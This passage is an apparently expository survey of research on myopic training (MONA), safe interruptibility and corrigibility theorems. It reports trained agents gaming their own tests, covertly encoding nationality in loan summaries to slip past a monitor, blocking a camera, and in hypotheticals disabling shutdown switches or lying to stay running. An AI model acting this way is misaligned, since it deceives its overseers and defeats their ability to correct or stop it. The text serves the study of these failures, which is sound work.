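A second theorem describes what the agent has an incentive to control. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this includes every later state and reward. Under MONA, it includes only the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a future hack, but it still has an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

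### What happened in the experiments

In each of its main comparisons, *MONA* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) trained two agents with the same rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward also reinforced the earlier steps that led to it, whereas under MONA it affected only the step at which it was given.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems and kept 500 others for evaluation.

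After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were cheating. One agent, asked to write a sorting program, wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The ordinary agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but did worse on independent tests. The setting was partly artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer. Otherwise, it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

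In the second setting, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while income minus expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. Each rewarded decision scored +1 and every other decision scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

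The MONA agents came close to that limit. The ordinary agents exceeded it with almost no penalties, because they had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, but the MONA agents' did not. The monitor does not seem to have caused the ordinary agents to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still encoded it in the tone of the summary.

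The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go into the hole, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box. An agent can earn more by using one box to block the camera and then pushing in both. One-step agents with accurate approval pushed in a single box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera.

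The researchers also varied the horizon in this setting. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, and when they removed the approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. The overseer's foresight and the agent's are therefore partly interchangeable. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon before it began to cheat. This fits the simple model of interference, in which the longest safe horizon increases with the effort needed to interfere.

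However, no theorem guarantees that a shorter horizon is safer. *MONA* gives an example in which an agent looking one step ahead gets a total of 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91. A short-sighted agent may also stumble on the first part of a hack because that part gives a high reward by itself, and then need only a few more steps to complete it.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. But the agents bid competitively under both ordinary training and MONA, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

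### A reproduction with a learned overseer

In most of the Camera Dropbox experiments, approval came from a perfect solution to the task, sometimes with errors added. Real overseers will not have a perfect solution. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) instead tested approval from simple learned classifiers.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast for neural-network agents. The ordinary agent blocked the camera 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time, while the MONA agent never blocked it and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. These figures come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm the published analysis but don't show that a new training run would give the same result.

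With learned approval, the best agent also never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations had only one run. With more training, the agents might learn either to do the task or to cheat.

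The classifiers also relied on a definition of the hack, although MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer does not need to recognise hacks. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the first minus the second.

### When the overseer cannot judge a step

A MONA agent learns a long-term strategy only if the overseer can see the value of its individual steps. *MONA* gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have given it low approval, so a MONA agent would not have learned to play it. This loss of performance is greatest where a superhuman agent would be most valuable. The researchers accept the loss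 for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, but did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025.

An overseer may also approve a bad step. In the programming task, for example, an agent can hack in a single step by writing code that lists the expected answer to each test. MONA does not prevent this. The researchers advise choosing steps small enough to evaluate, arguing that a single step offers fewer ways to mislead the overseer and does less damage. In a discussion of *MONA*, Shah also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many simple mistakes, though an agent that often clicks the wrong link can still correct itself on the next step.

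Another remedy is to improve the overseer's forecasting. *MONA* lists six ways to produce the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for the approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer complete the task personally | Very safe, but excludes plans the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of the action's value | Allows plans that the overseer can evaluate but could not have devised |
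| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| The result when the overseer completes the task | The agent can steer the overseer into finishing a hack |
| The result when the agent completes the task in a simulator | Similar to ordinary reinforcement learning, except for anything the simulator omits |
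| The result when the agent completes the task for real | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments with language models used the second method. The researchers also tried something like the fourth in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to take nationality into account. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but the hack returned because the approval depended on the hack's result.

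### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) that long-term aims would return through the approval in much the same way. The essay predates MONA, but most of its arguments apply to any method that rewards each step according to a forecast.

Ngo first argues that people find it much easier to recognise a good outcome than to predict which action will lead to one. The designers of AlphaGo could reward it for winning, whereas rating each of its moves in advance would have required an overseer who played better than AlphaGo. Likewise, it is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction than from a draft.

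The second point is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Ngo shows that an ordinary agent with discount factor γ would behave in the same way if its reward for moving from state s to state s′ were

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

For example, suppose the overseer gives the robot's repair an approval of 4, the best action afterwards has an approval of 5, and γ is 0.8. Then R = 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. A patient robot values the repair at 0 now plus 0.8 × 5 later, which is again 4. Since both robots would benefit from working out which actions lead to good results, Ngo concludes that myopic training does not by itself prevent an agent from making long-term plans.

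The equivalence is correct, but it requires an unusual reward, one that subtracts at each step exactly what the agent stands to gain by reaching a state with high approval. Rewarding approval at every step without this subtraction would give a patient agent a reason to steer towards states where approval is easy to get. Ngo also notes that the equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its training, but doubts that an agent would discover such tampering by accident.

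Ngo's third argument is about manipulation. An agent might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda in favour of AI in the planned book. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda and may be swayed into approving the paragraph that leads to it. If the prediction is vague, it may be too vague for training an agent on complex work. For example, an overseer can't reward an agent for making the right bolts for a rocket without foreseeing which ones it will need.

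### The replies

Shah, who later co-wrote MONA, agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks myopically, but still defended it. He argued that a small mistake in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic strategy optimal, because the agent searches for whatever scores highest over the long run. A small mistake in approval is less likely to do this, because people do not usually approve of actions that look catastrophic. Ngo replied that people who could recognise such actions could also penalise them under ordinary training.

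Another reply was that every behaviour, even random behaviour, is optimal for some reward function, so the existence of an equivalent reward does not show that an approval-trained agent will seek power. For that to happen, many separate judgements would have to add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that they might well, since an overseer who wants results will approve of steps that give the agent more power to achieve them.

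AI researcher Evan Hubinger proposed rewarding the agent for matching what the overseer would have done. Nobody would then have to forecast the consequences of the agent's actions, and the agent would earn no reward for manipulation. Ngo accepted this as a reasonable exception but doubted that agents trained this way could compete with others.

By the end of the exchange, the main disagreement was whether people can judge a step without estimating its consequences. Shah expected overseers to be stronger than the agents they train, for example because AI systems would debate each step in front of them. If so, an overseer could give useful approval without observing the outcome.

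The experiments support part of each position. The loan experiment with the frozen model resembles Ngo's scenario of an overseer who simulates the future, and manipulation did return. But in the main experiments, approval based on judgement alone was good enough for competent work, even though the graders ignored how well the tests covered the problem. However, those tasks had only two steps, and the second earned its actual reward at once, so nobody had to forecast a step's value far in advance, which Ngo considers the hardest case.

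Approval is one way for long-term aims to return, but a model may also acquire long-term goals that its training never rewarded. Carlsmith argues that episodes designed to produce long-term planning make this more likely, even if the episodes are short.

### What MONA shows about shutdown

None of the experiments includes a shutdown command. *MONA* mentions the shutdown problem only in passing, as one reason why developers may be unable to correct a faulty system once it has started work. The programming and loan results are therefore evidence only about reward hacking.

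Camera Dropbox comes closer, although the researchers present it as an example of sensor tampering. The camera ends the episode, and the ordinary agent disables it to continue and collect another reward. Even thirty extra steps would reduce its total reward by only 0.3, while the second box adds 1. The one-step agent does not disable the camera. But the approval came from a solution that lets the episode end after one box, so the overseer's forecasts already favoured stopping.

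An overseer with different priorities could produce the opposite result. The coffee robot's owners will switch it off after the third hour of a ten-hour day. In the third hour, it can either deliver one last cup or disconnect its switch and deliver seven more cups later. If the overseer counts only cups, both those delivered now and those forecast for later, delivering the cup scores 1 + 0 and disconnecting the switch scores 0 + 7. The one-step robot therefore disconnects the switch, as a patient robot would. This follows from the theorem on ideal approval, because a one-step agent that performs the whole task optimally also resists shutdown whenever resisting is optimal.

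Short-sightedness alone does not let MONA escape Thornley's Third Theorem. The agent's score ignores the future, but a useful MONA agent still behaves patiently, giving up results now for better results later because the overseer approves of the trade. The overseer protects the switch by withholding approval from interference, even when interference would lead to more coffee. Withholding approval in this way violates a different premise of the theorem, Pareto Indifference, because interference then counts against a history whatever its results.

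MONA still has an advantage over penalising a patient agent for interference, because penalties leave the loopholes that Soares and colleagues feared. A MONA agent earns nothing from an unfamiliar method of interference unless the overseer thinks the action is useful. If the robot spends an hour rewiring a panel for no apparent purpose, it loses the reward for a cup and receives no approval. It might persuade the overseer that the rewiring was a repair, but it could make the same claim about a harmless action, so disabling the switch would gain it nothing extra.

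## Safety guarantees that hold only eventually or for a fixed period

The 1988 protocol guarantees a decision only after the network has stabilized. A designer could similarly require an agent to accept shutdown only from some later time on, or only for a fixed number of steps. BoMAI's limit theorem is an eventual guarantee of this sort. The best-known eventual guarantees are for agents that people interrupt during learning.

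### Learning without avoiding interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. By shutting it down to keep it dry, its owners have taught it to avoid being interrupted. Another robot might learn to avoid interruptions by disabling its shutdown button.

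Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls this a subproblem of corrigibility: interrupting an agent must not teach it to avoid later interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. Their scheme has three parts:

- A rule for when to interrupt, for example when an operator presses a button or the robot nears a cliff.
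- An interruption policy, which is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping all movement.
- A sequence of probabilities θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on. When the rule calls for an interruption at step t, the agent obeys with probability θₜ.

The agent is deliberately designed to ignore the button sometimes, because an agent that always stops in the same place never learns what would have happened if it had continued. The probability that it obeys the button starts below 1 and rises towards 1.

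An agent is safely interruptible if, for every rule about when to interrupt it and every policy it follows while interrupted, some sequence of interruption probabilities approaching 1 lets its own choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In the limit, it has no reason to prevent interruptions or cause them. It also has no reason to protect the interruption button, and would dismantle it if it needed the parts. The compensation design that Soares and colleagues examined also gives the agent no reason to protect the button.

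One schedule in the proofs is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores the button 14 percent of the time at step 1,000, 7 percent at step 1,000,000, and 1 percent only after about 10⁴³ steps. A smaller c makes the agent obey sooner but learn more slowly wherever people interrupt it.

The agent may ignore the button only briefly, because it draws a new random number at every step. If an operator holds the button down around step 1,000, the chance that the agent ignores it for three steps in a row is about 0.3 percent. But if someone presses the button at regular intervals, the expected number of ignored presses grows without limit, because the chance of ignoring each one, 1/log t, shrinks so slowly. Under this schedule the rate of disobedience falls to zero, but there is no step after which the agent always obeys.

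### Q-learning, Sarsa and an idealized agent

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that estimate how much discounted reward will follow each action in each state. Both update an estimate by adding the reward just received to the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if the agent doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes. If an interruption forces a poor action, Sarsa therefore lowers its estimate for the preceding action, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not.

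Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor γ of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can take 0.9 and stay, or take 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, but an operator may interrupt it, in which case it earns 0 for that step. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 2 and earning 0.9 at every step is worth 1.8, so the agent should move. If it obeys interruptions at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. A strictly myopic agent would move, because 1 is more than 0.9 and any interruption comes a step later.

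A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption imposed.

The proofs for both algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. Under these assumptions nothing is irreversible, so the agent cannot permanently break its button and its owners cannot permanently switch it off. The results therefore apply to pauses, not to the permanent shutdown that concerns Thornley and Soares.

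Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealized agent that needs no such assumption, though no real computer could run it. The agent works through a list of all the deterministic environments that a computer could simulate and plans with the first one that fits its experience so far. Now and then it acts at random for a while to test that choice. The original version explored so rarely that θₜ would have had to be 1 − 1/log log t, and it would have ignored at least one press in ten until a step whose number has more than 9,500 digits. Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often, which allows the faster schedule 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

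This agent has a weaker guarantee. Its average shortfall from the best behaviour goes to zero, so lapses can recur forever as long as they become rare. Because mistakes in these environments can be permanent, the definition of optimality compares the agent with an ideal one that starts from the same history. If the agent burns down the warehouse while learning, the ideal agent also starts with the warehouse burned down, so the learning agent can still count as optimal. The theorem therefore allows irreversible harm, which the Q-learning result assumes cannot happen.

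It is also unclear whether the approach extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. These include the usual reinforcement learning methods for training language models. The approach also does not suit interruptions on a fixed timetable, such as an hour every night at 2 a.m., because operators would want the agent to prepare by bringing its work to a safe stopping point.

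### When agents learn from each other's interruptions

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to several agents. The paper is one of the few direct links between the two fields, because Guerraoui specializes in distributed computing.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. His controls work perfectly, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car learns to tailgate because arriving sooner outweighs a small penalty for following too closely. Making each car safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from the interruptions to Adam's car.

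Agents that keep adapting to one another may never settle on optimal behaviour, so the new definition doesn't refer to an optimum. It requires that the agents keep exploring everything while θₜ rises to 1, and that what an agent learns from a given state and action never depends on θₜ. The second requirement applies from the first step, but it covers only what the agents learn. The agents are still guaranteed to obey only in the limit.

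Q-learning agents meet the definition if each can see what all the others do, but not if each sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward when their choices match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1, which the second already prefers. When the first agent chooses 0, it earns the reward only if the second tries 0 while exploring. If the second explores 10 percent of the time, picking at random, this happens 5 percent of the time without interruptions but only 0.5 percent when θₜ is 0.9. The first agent can't see why this happens less often, so its estimate of the value of choosing 0 falls.

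The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard the steps where one was. Discarding steps could mislead the agents if interruptions happened only on arrival in a particular state, because they would conclude that they could never reach it. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because interruptions in their model do not depend on a step's outcome. Interruptions can still affect which of several stable patterns of behaviour the agents end up in, because they give the agents more practice in some states than in others.

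El Mhamdi and colleagues use "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing, for an operator who interrupts in the worst possible way. Their definition is meant to protect the agents' learning from a faulty operator, whereas the shutdown problem is about protecting people from a faulty agent.

### Postponing safety instead of progress

Eventual obedience reverses the priorities of Dwork and colleagues, who let only termination wait.

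| | Before the unknown moment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus under partial synchrony | The computers never disagree, but may not decide | They decide, and still never disagree |
| An eventually corrigible agent | It may do useful work, but may also resist shutdown | It works and accepts shutdown |

The reversal also turns a safety property into a liveness property. "The agent always obeys the button" is a safety property because one ignored press violates it for good. "From some time on, the agent always obeys the button" is a liveness property because an agent that has ignored a thousand presses can still satisfy it by obeying all the rest. No finite record of the agent's behaviour could therefore prove the guarantee false. Partial synchrony postpones termination, which was already a liveness property, so it gives up much less.

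The consequences of delay also differ. A database that decides an hour late has not committed to anything in the meantime. But if an agent copies itself to other computers in its first week, its perfect obedience from the second week on does not undo the copying.

Operators of an eventually corrigible agent also need to know when the dangerous period is over, so that they can decide when to trust the agent with something valuable. The limit theorems do not specify when that is. In the consensus protocol, nobody has to know when the network stabilizes, because acting too early does no harm.

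A closer counterpart to partial synchrony would be an agent that obeys from the first step but might never become useful. Setting θₜ to 1 from the start makes the agent obey. But if people stopped the warehouse robot every time it went outside, it would never learn what carrying boxes earns. If its initial estimate was low, it would stay indoors and so still avoid interruptions. Computers in a consensus protocol can guarantee agreement without learning anything about the network, but this kind of agent needs experience to lose its bias against interruptions, so its designers can't fully separate safety from progress.

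### When the delay is acceptable

A guarantee that holds only eventually can be good enough if people can contain the early failures and undo them. A simulated robot that ignores a stop command damages nothing, and its developers can restart the program.

Orseau and Armstrong point to a simple version of this approach, in which the agent trains until it behaves optimally and interruptions are added only afterwards. An optimal policy meets their definition with any sequence of interruption probabilities, so the trained agent can obey every time. The delay then falls entirely within training. The approach works only if the agent has finished learning and its surroundings stay the same. Orseau and Armstrong regard an agent that goes on learning in a changing environment as the real difficulty. A robot moved from a simulator to a warehouse meets situations it has never practised, and a guarantee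 about the limit of learning in the simulator does not cover them.

In a warehouse, the worst single failure matters more than the failure rate. With c = 1 and a press every 100 steps, the agent fails to respond immediately to about 12 of the first 100 presses. That may be acceptable if the robot moves slowly behind a fence and can at worst crush a box, but not if one of the 12 failures could cause a fatal collision. A brake that the robot cannot affect would solve the problem, but the safety would then come from the brake rather than the agent.

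### Why no test covers all time

Operators could instead ask for full safety over a fixed period. One reason not to ask for more is Nayebi's proof that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and disables its own off-switch only if P halts. The agent violates corrigibility exactly when P halts, so a perfect safety test would solve the halting problem. For example, P might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Certifying that agent as safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

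If a computer can simulate the agent and its environment exactly, a program that checks longer and longer runs will eventually find a violation if one is possible. But if none is possible, the program will never finish, because good behaviour over any finite period doesn't rule out a later violation.

The theorem rules out a test that works for every agent, but not proofs that particular agents are safe. Nayebi considers restricting the class of agents but doubts that developers would accept it. Nayebi also argues that oversight methods such as debate between AI systems don't remove the barrier, because a version of the halting problem remains for programs that can consult them.

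Real systems do not fit the theorem exactly. Agarwal notes that a language model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision cannot simulate every possible computer, so checking it is extremely hard in general but not undecidable. An agent with access to files and other programs comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, although any physical storage is finite.

### Checking a limited number of steps

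Limiting the check to H steps removes the undecidability. If the agent's random choices are coin flips, a checker can in principle try every combination, but this is slow because 100 flips have about 10³⁰ outcomes. Nayebi states the much stronger result that a randomized test can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero.

The proof does not establish this. The test simulates the agent many times, estimates how often it violates corrigibility, and passes the agent if the estimate is below 1/4. An agent with a 10 percent chance of disabling its switch would usually pass. The proof bounds the estimate's error only by 1/2, so it does not guarantee that even a perfectly safe agent passes. More runs would fix that problem, but the test would still reliably reject only agents whose chance of violating corrigibility is about one half or more.

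A different threshold would not fix the result. Consider an agent that guesses a random solution to a very large sudoku and disables its switch only if the guess is right. The chance that it disables the switch is above zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to test whether that chance is exactly zero would therefore also be a fast way to test whether any such puzzle is solvable. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can determine solvability for all puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, so the proposition is very probably false as stated.

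However, sampling can rule out violations above a chosen probability. If the true chance of a violation is 0.1 percent or more, about 3,000 runs will include at least one, with 95 percent confidence. A chance of one in a million requires about 3 million runs. Nayebi's test also adds random noise to each run's result to protect private data. With this noise, telling 0.1 percent from zero would take roughly 20 million runs, even at the weakest privacy setting the proposition allows. All these figures assume that the simulation matches the conditions in which the agent will work.

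### Repeating the check

Since no check covers all time, operators would have to repeat it. Suppose that in each period there is a 0.1 percent chance of a miss, meaning that the agent passes the check and then violates corrigibility anyway. If the periods are independent, the chance of no miss in 1,000 periods is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the chance of at least one miss is about 63 percent. For that to fall to 1 percent, the chance per period would have to be about one in 100,000, and ruling out a higher chance per period would take about 300,000 clean runs before every period.

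Independence matters a great deal here. If every miss came from one hidden flaw, which the agent has with probability 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one miss would stay at 0.1 percent however many periods passed. But every check would miss an agent with the flaw. The expected number of misses in 1,000 periods is one whether or not the misses are independent.

If periods are independent and each has the same chance of a miss, a miss is certain in the long run. Operators could avoid this by making each check stricter than the last. If the chance starts at 0.1 percent and halves every period, the total chance of a miss stays below 0.2 percent forever. But the number of runs would have to double with each check, so the twenty-first would need about a million times as many as the first.

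Repetition helps in consensus, where one successful attempt is enough, but it works against a safety check, because even a thousand successes do not make up for one serious miss.

### Harm that appears after the check

An agent can also behave well throughout the checked period and cause harm later. In the last minute of a checked day, the coffee robot might schedule a program that disables its button the following week. The button still works that day, and the program may look like routine maintenance.

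Nayebi's definition of corrigibility covers some of these cases, because it requires every new agent that an agent creates to stay corrigible in all future rounds. But this requirement makes compliance undecidable again. At its last checked step, an agent could create the agent from the halting proof, and no general test could determine whether doing so broke the rule. Nayebi proposes designing the action that creates agents so that new agents always inherit their creator's safety values. This would not cover ordinary programs, deliveries or instructions to people, all of which can have delayed effects.

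Operators could inspect the situation at the end of each period as well as the agent's behaviour during it. They could test the button, cancel scheduled programs and look for copies of the agent. In principle, such inspections can support a permanent guarantee. If every period that starts in an acceptable state is safe and ends in an acceptable state, then one acceptable start makes all later periods safe. Engineers verify simple controllers this way, but they have to prove that the condition holds for every acceptable state. For a learned agent in an open-ended environment, Agarwal's second barrier is an obstacle to such a proof, because a finite number of tests can't cover all those states.

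Another option is to keep the agent off unless it has passed a check for the coming period. If a check fails or takes too long, the work is delayed, which again puts safety before progress, as protocols for partial synchrony do. But this works only if the operators can still turn the agent off when the period ends.

A limited horizon would help here. An agent that cares about results beyond the checked period may gain by waiting to interfere with the shutdown button until that period ends. An agent whose objective has a fixed end date within the period gains nothing from a button that fails afterward. It could still cause such a failure by accident, and it would have no reason to prevent one.

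## Agents with short-sighted safety rules and long-range task planning

Under eventual obedience, an agent can work before it is safe. Two other designs put safety first, as the 1988 consensus protocol does. Nayebi gives an agent short-sighted safety rules that take priority over its task. Thornley sets no limit on how far ahead an agent plans, but trains it to have no preference about how long it runs.

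### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi begins with a one-round game. An assistant can disable its off-switch and act, propose the action and wait for a person's answer, or shut itself down. It can also send the person a message. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or turns it off. Neither can see the whole situation. The assistant scores the round on five objectives and multiplies each score by a weight.

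| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down | 7 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, falling to −1 as it changes | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement it makes is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if a list of other goals remains as achievable as before, falling to −1 as they change | 3 |
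| Task reward | Between −B and B | 1 |

The goals on the low-impact list might include keeping the power supply intact. Nayebi's latest version, from February 2026, compares the assistant's action with doing nothing at that step. It also adds a goal of leaving the assistant's objectives and weights unchanged.

The weights α₁ to α₅ must fall in order and meet three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

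α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the size of the smallest non-zero low-impact penalty, and it is at most 1. The example weights meet all three conditions when B and c are both 1.

Nayebi's first theorem is that every optimal assistant then waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids unnecessary impact, and does its task as well as it can within those limits. The proof is that replacing any forbidden choice with a permitted one raises the total. With the example weights, the worst possible round in which the assistant waits scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. The best round in which it doesn't wait scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting is better whatever the task and however the person is likely to answer.

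The same priority made the consensus protocol safe. If an operator took a day to reply, the coffee robot would lose a day's work but would not act without permission.

The theorem guarantees that people can control the assistant, but whether the results are good depends on how they use that control. Nayebi gives the example of an operator who approves every proposal, including harmful ones. The assistant is fully corrigible, yet people are worse off than if they had turned it off. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the operator turns the assistant off whenever going ahead has a worse expected result than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

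### The theorem for several rounds

A useful agent has to act more than once. In Nayebi's second setting, the assistant adds up its weighted scores, discounted by γ, over T rounds.

Correcting a lie now gains the assistant a certain amount in the present round, but it may change everything that follows. The theorem therefore needs the present gain to exceed any possible later loss. The smallest gains from correcting an unauthorised action, a lie and an avoidable impact are, respectively:

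Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

No round can score more than B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, or less than −B_max. A correction could therefore cost up to 2B_max in every later round. The theorem assumes that each of the three margins is larger than the discounted total of those losses:

Δ > 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ)

Nayebi asserts that when c is 1, suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3, and that limiting the size of rewards handles higher values of γ. But the proof treats each weight increase separately, and raising any weight also raises B_max, which makes the other two conditions harder to meet.

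A short calculation, which is not in Nayebi's paper, gives a much lower limit. Since c is at most 1, Δ₃ is less than α₄. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. The condition on Δ₃ then implies

α₄ > Δ₃ > 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ) > 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ)

Dividing by α₄ gives 1 − γ > 8γ, so γ must be below 1/9.

Using all three margins lowers the limit further. Let m be the smallest of them. Then α₂, α₃ and α₄ are each more than m. Since Δ₁ is at least m, α₁ is more than α₃ + ½α₄ + ½m, which is more than 2m. B_max is therefore more than 5m, and the same steps give γ < 1/11, or about 0.09.

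Most choices of weights require a smaller γ. The example weights, with margins of 1, 3 and 1 and a B_max of 20, require γ to be below 1/41. A longer list of low-impact goals also lowers the maximum γ, because the penalty is an average over the list. An action that ruins only one of ten goals has a penalty of 0.1. With c at 0.1, γ has to be below 1/92.

Limiting the size of rewards cannot make patient agents meet the condition, because it reduces the present gain as well as the later losses. If every round's total lies between −b and b, a correction gains at most 2b now and might lose 2bγ/(1 − γ) later. The gain can exceed that possible loss only if the discount factor γ is below 1/2.

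The guarantee covers only very impatient agents. At a discount factor below 1/11, the coffee robot would rather deliver one cup now than eleven in the next round. Designers could make each round last a day, but then the operator would give approval only once a day, and the safety objectives would apply to the day as a whole.

### Why patience is a real problem for this design

The margin condition is sufficient for the proof, so an agent that fails it could still behave well. But a patient agent with these objectives can have a reason to lie. Suppose that the truth would lead the operator to turn the assistant off, whereas one lie would keep it running. With the example weights, the lie costs 8 in the present round. While the assistant runs, it can earn 7 in every later round for deferring to the operator, and once it is off, it no longer earns this. If its other scores are the same either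 way and many rounds remain, it gains by lying whenever

7γ/(1 − γ) > 8

which means whenever γ is above about 0.53. The reward for deference has itself become a reason to stay on.

The weighted total is still a single discounted reward, and Nayebi's own Proposition 1 rules out corrigibility for rewards of that kind. There is no contradiction because the theorem's rewards are bounded and no action in its model can replace them with much higher ones.

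Nayebi does allow for an agent that has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly. The bound on the probability of failure is proportional to these errors, but also to

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

For ten rounds with γ = 0.05, this sum is about 540 billion, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. Lowering γ makes the margin condition easier to meet but increases this sum.

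The theorem also bounds gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent commits no violation, the chance that this loss ever exceeds a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and T = 10, this guarantees only that the chance is at most 98.8 percent.

### The exchange about one-step tests

A commenter in an online discussion of the design doubted that ranked objectives could work in an agent that maximises expected scores. Under a strict ranking, lower objectives matter only when the higher ones tie. In an uncertain world, almost any two actions differ at least slightly in their expected effect on the top objective, so the agent would spend all its effort on that objective and never get to its task. The commenter concluded that the approach works only if the agent is myopic about the higher objectives and practically certain about everything that affects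 them.

Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are one-step tests. The assistant satisfies deference in each round by waiting, and low impact is measured by comparing the present action with doing nothing. Only the task reward depends on future rounds, and since it ranks last, discounting does not affect the safety objectives. The commenter accepted that the formal design achieves this, and saw the remaining challenge as building a real AI system that is selectively myopic in this way. The commenter added that an agent is most likely to be certain about its own next action.

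Nayebi's description fits the one-round game, but the multi-round theorem adds up future safety scores as well as future task rewards. That is why the patient assistant in the example lies to protect its later deference scores.

A different formula, which Nayebi doesn't propose, would fit the description of an agent that is patient about its task but strictly myopic about safety. In each round, the agent could add the present round's safety scores to the discounted total of all its task rewards. That total is at most B/(1 − γ), so the three original weight conditions still suffice with B/(1 − γ) in place of B. With B and c at 1 and γ = 0.99, the weights 403, 203, 202, 201 and 1 meet them. The replacement argument from the one-round game then works for any discount factor below 1.

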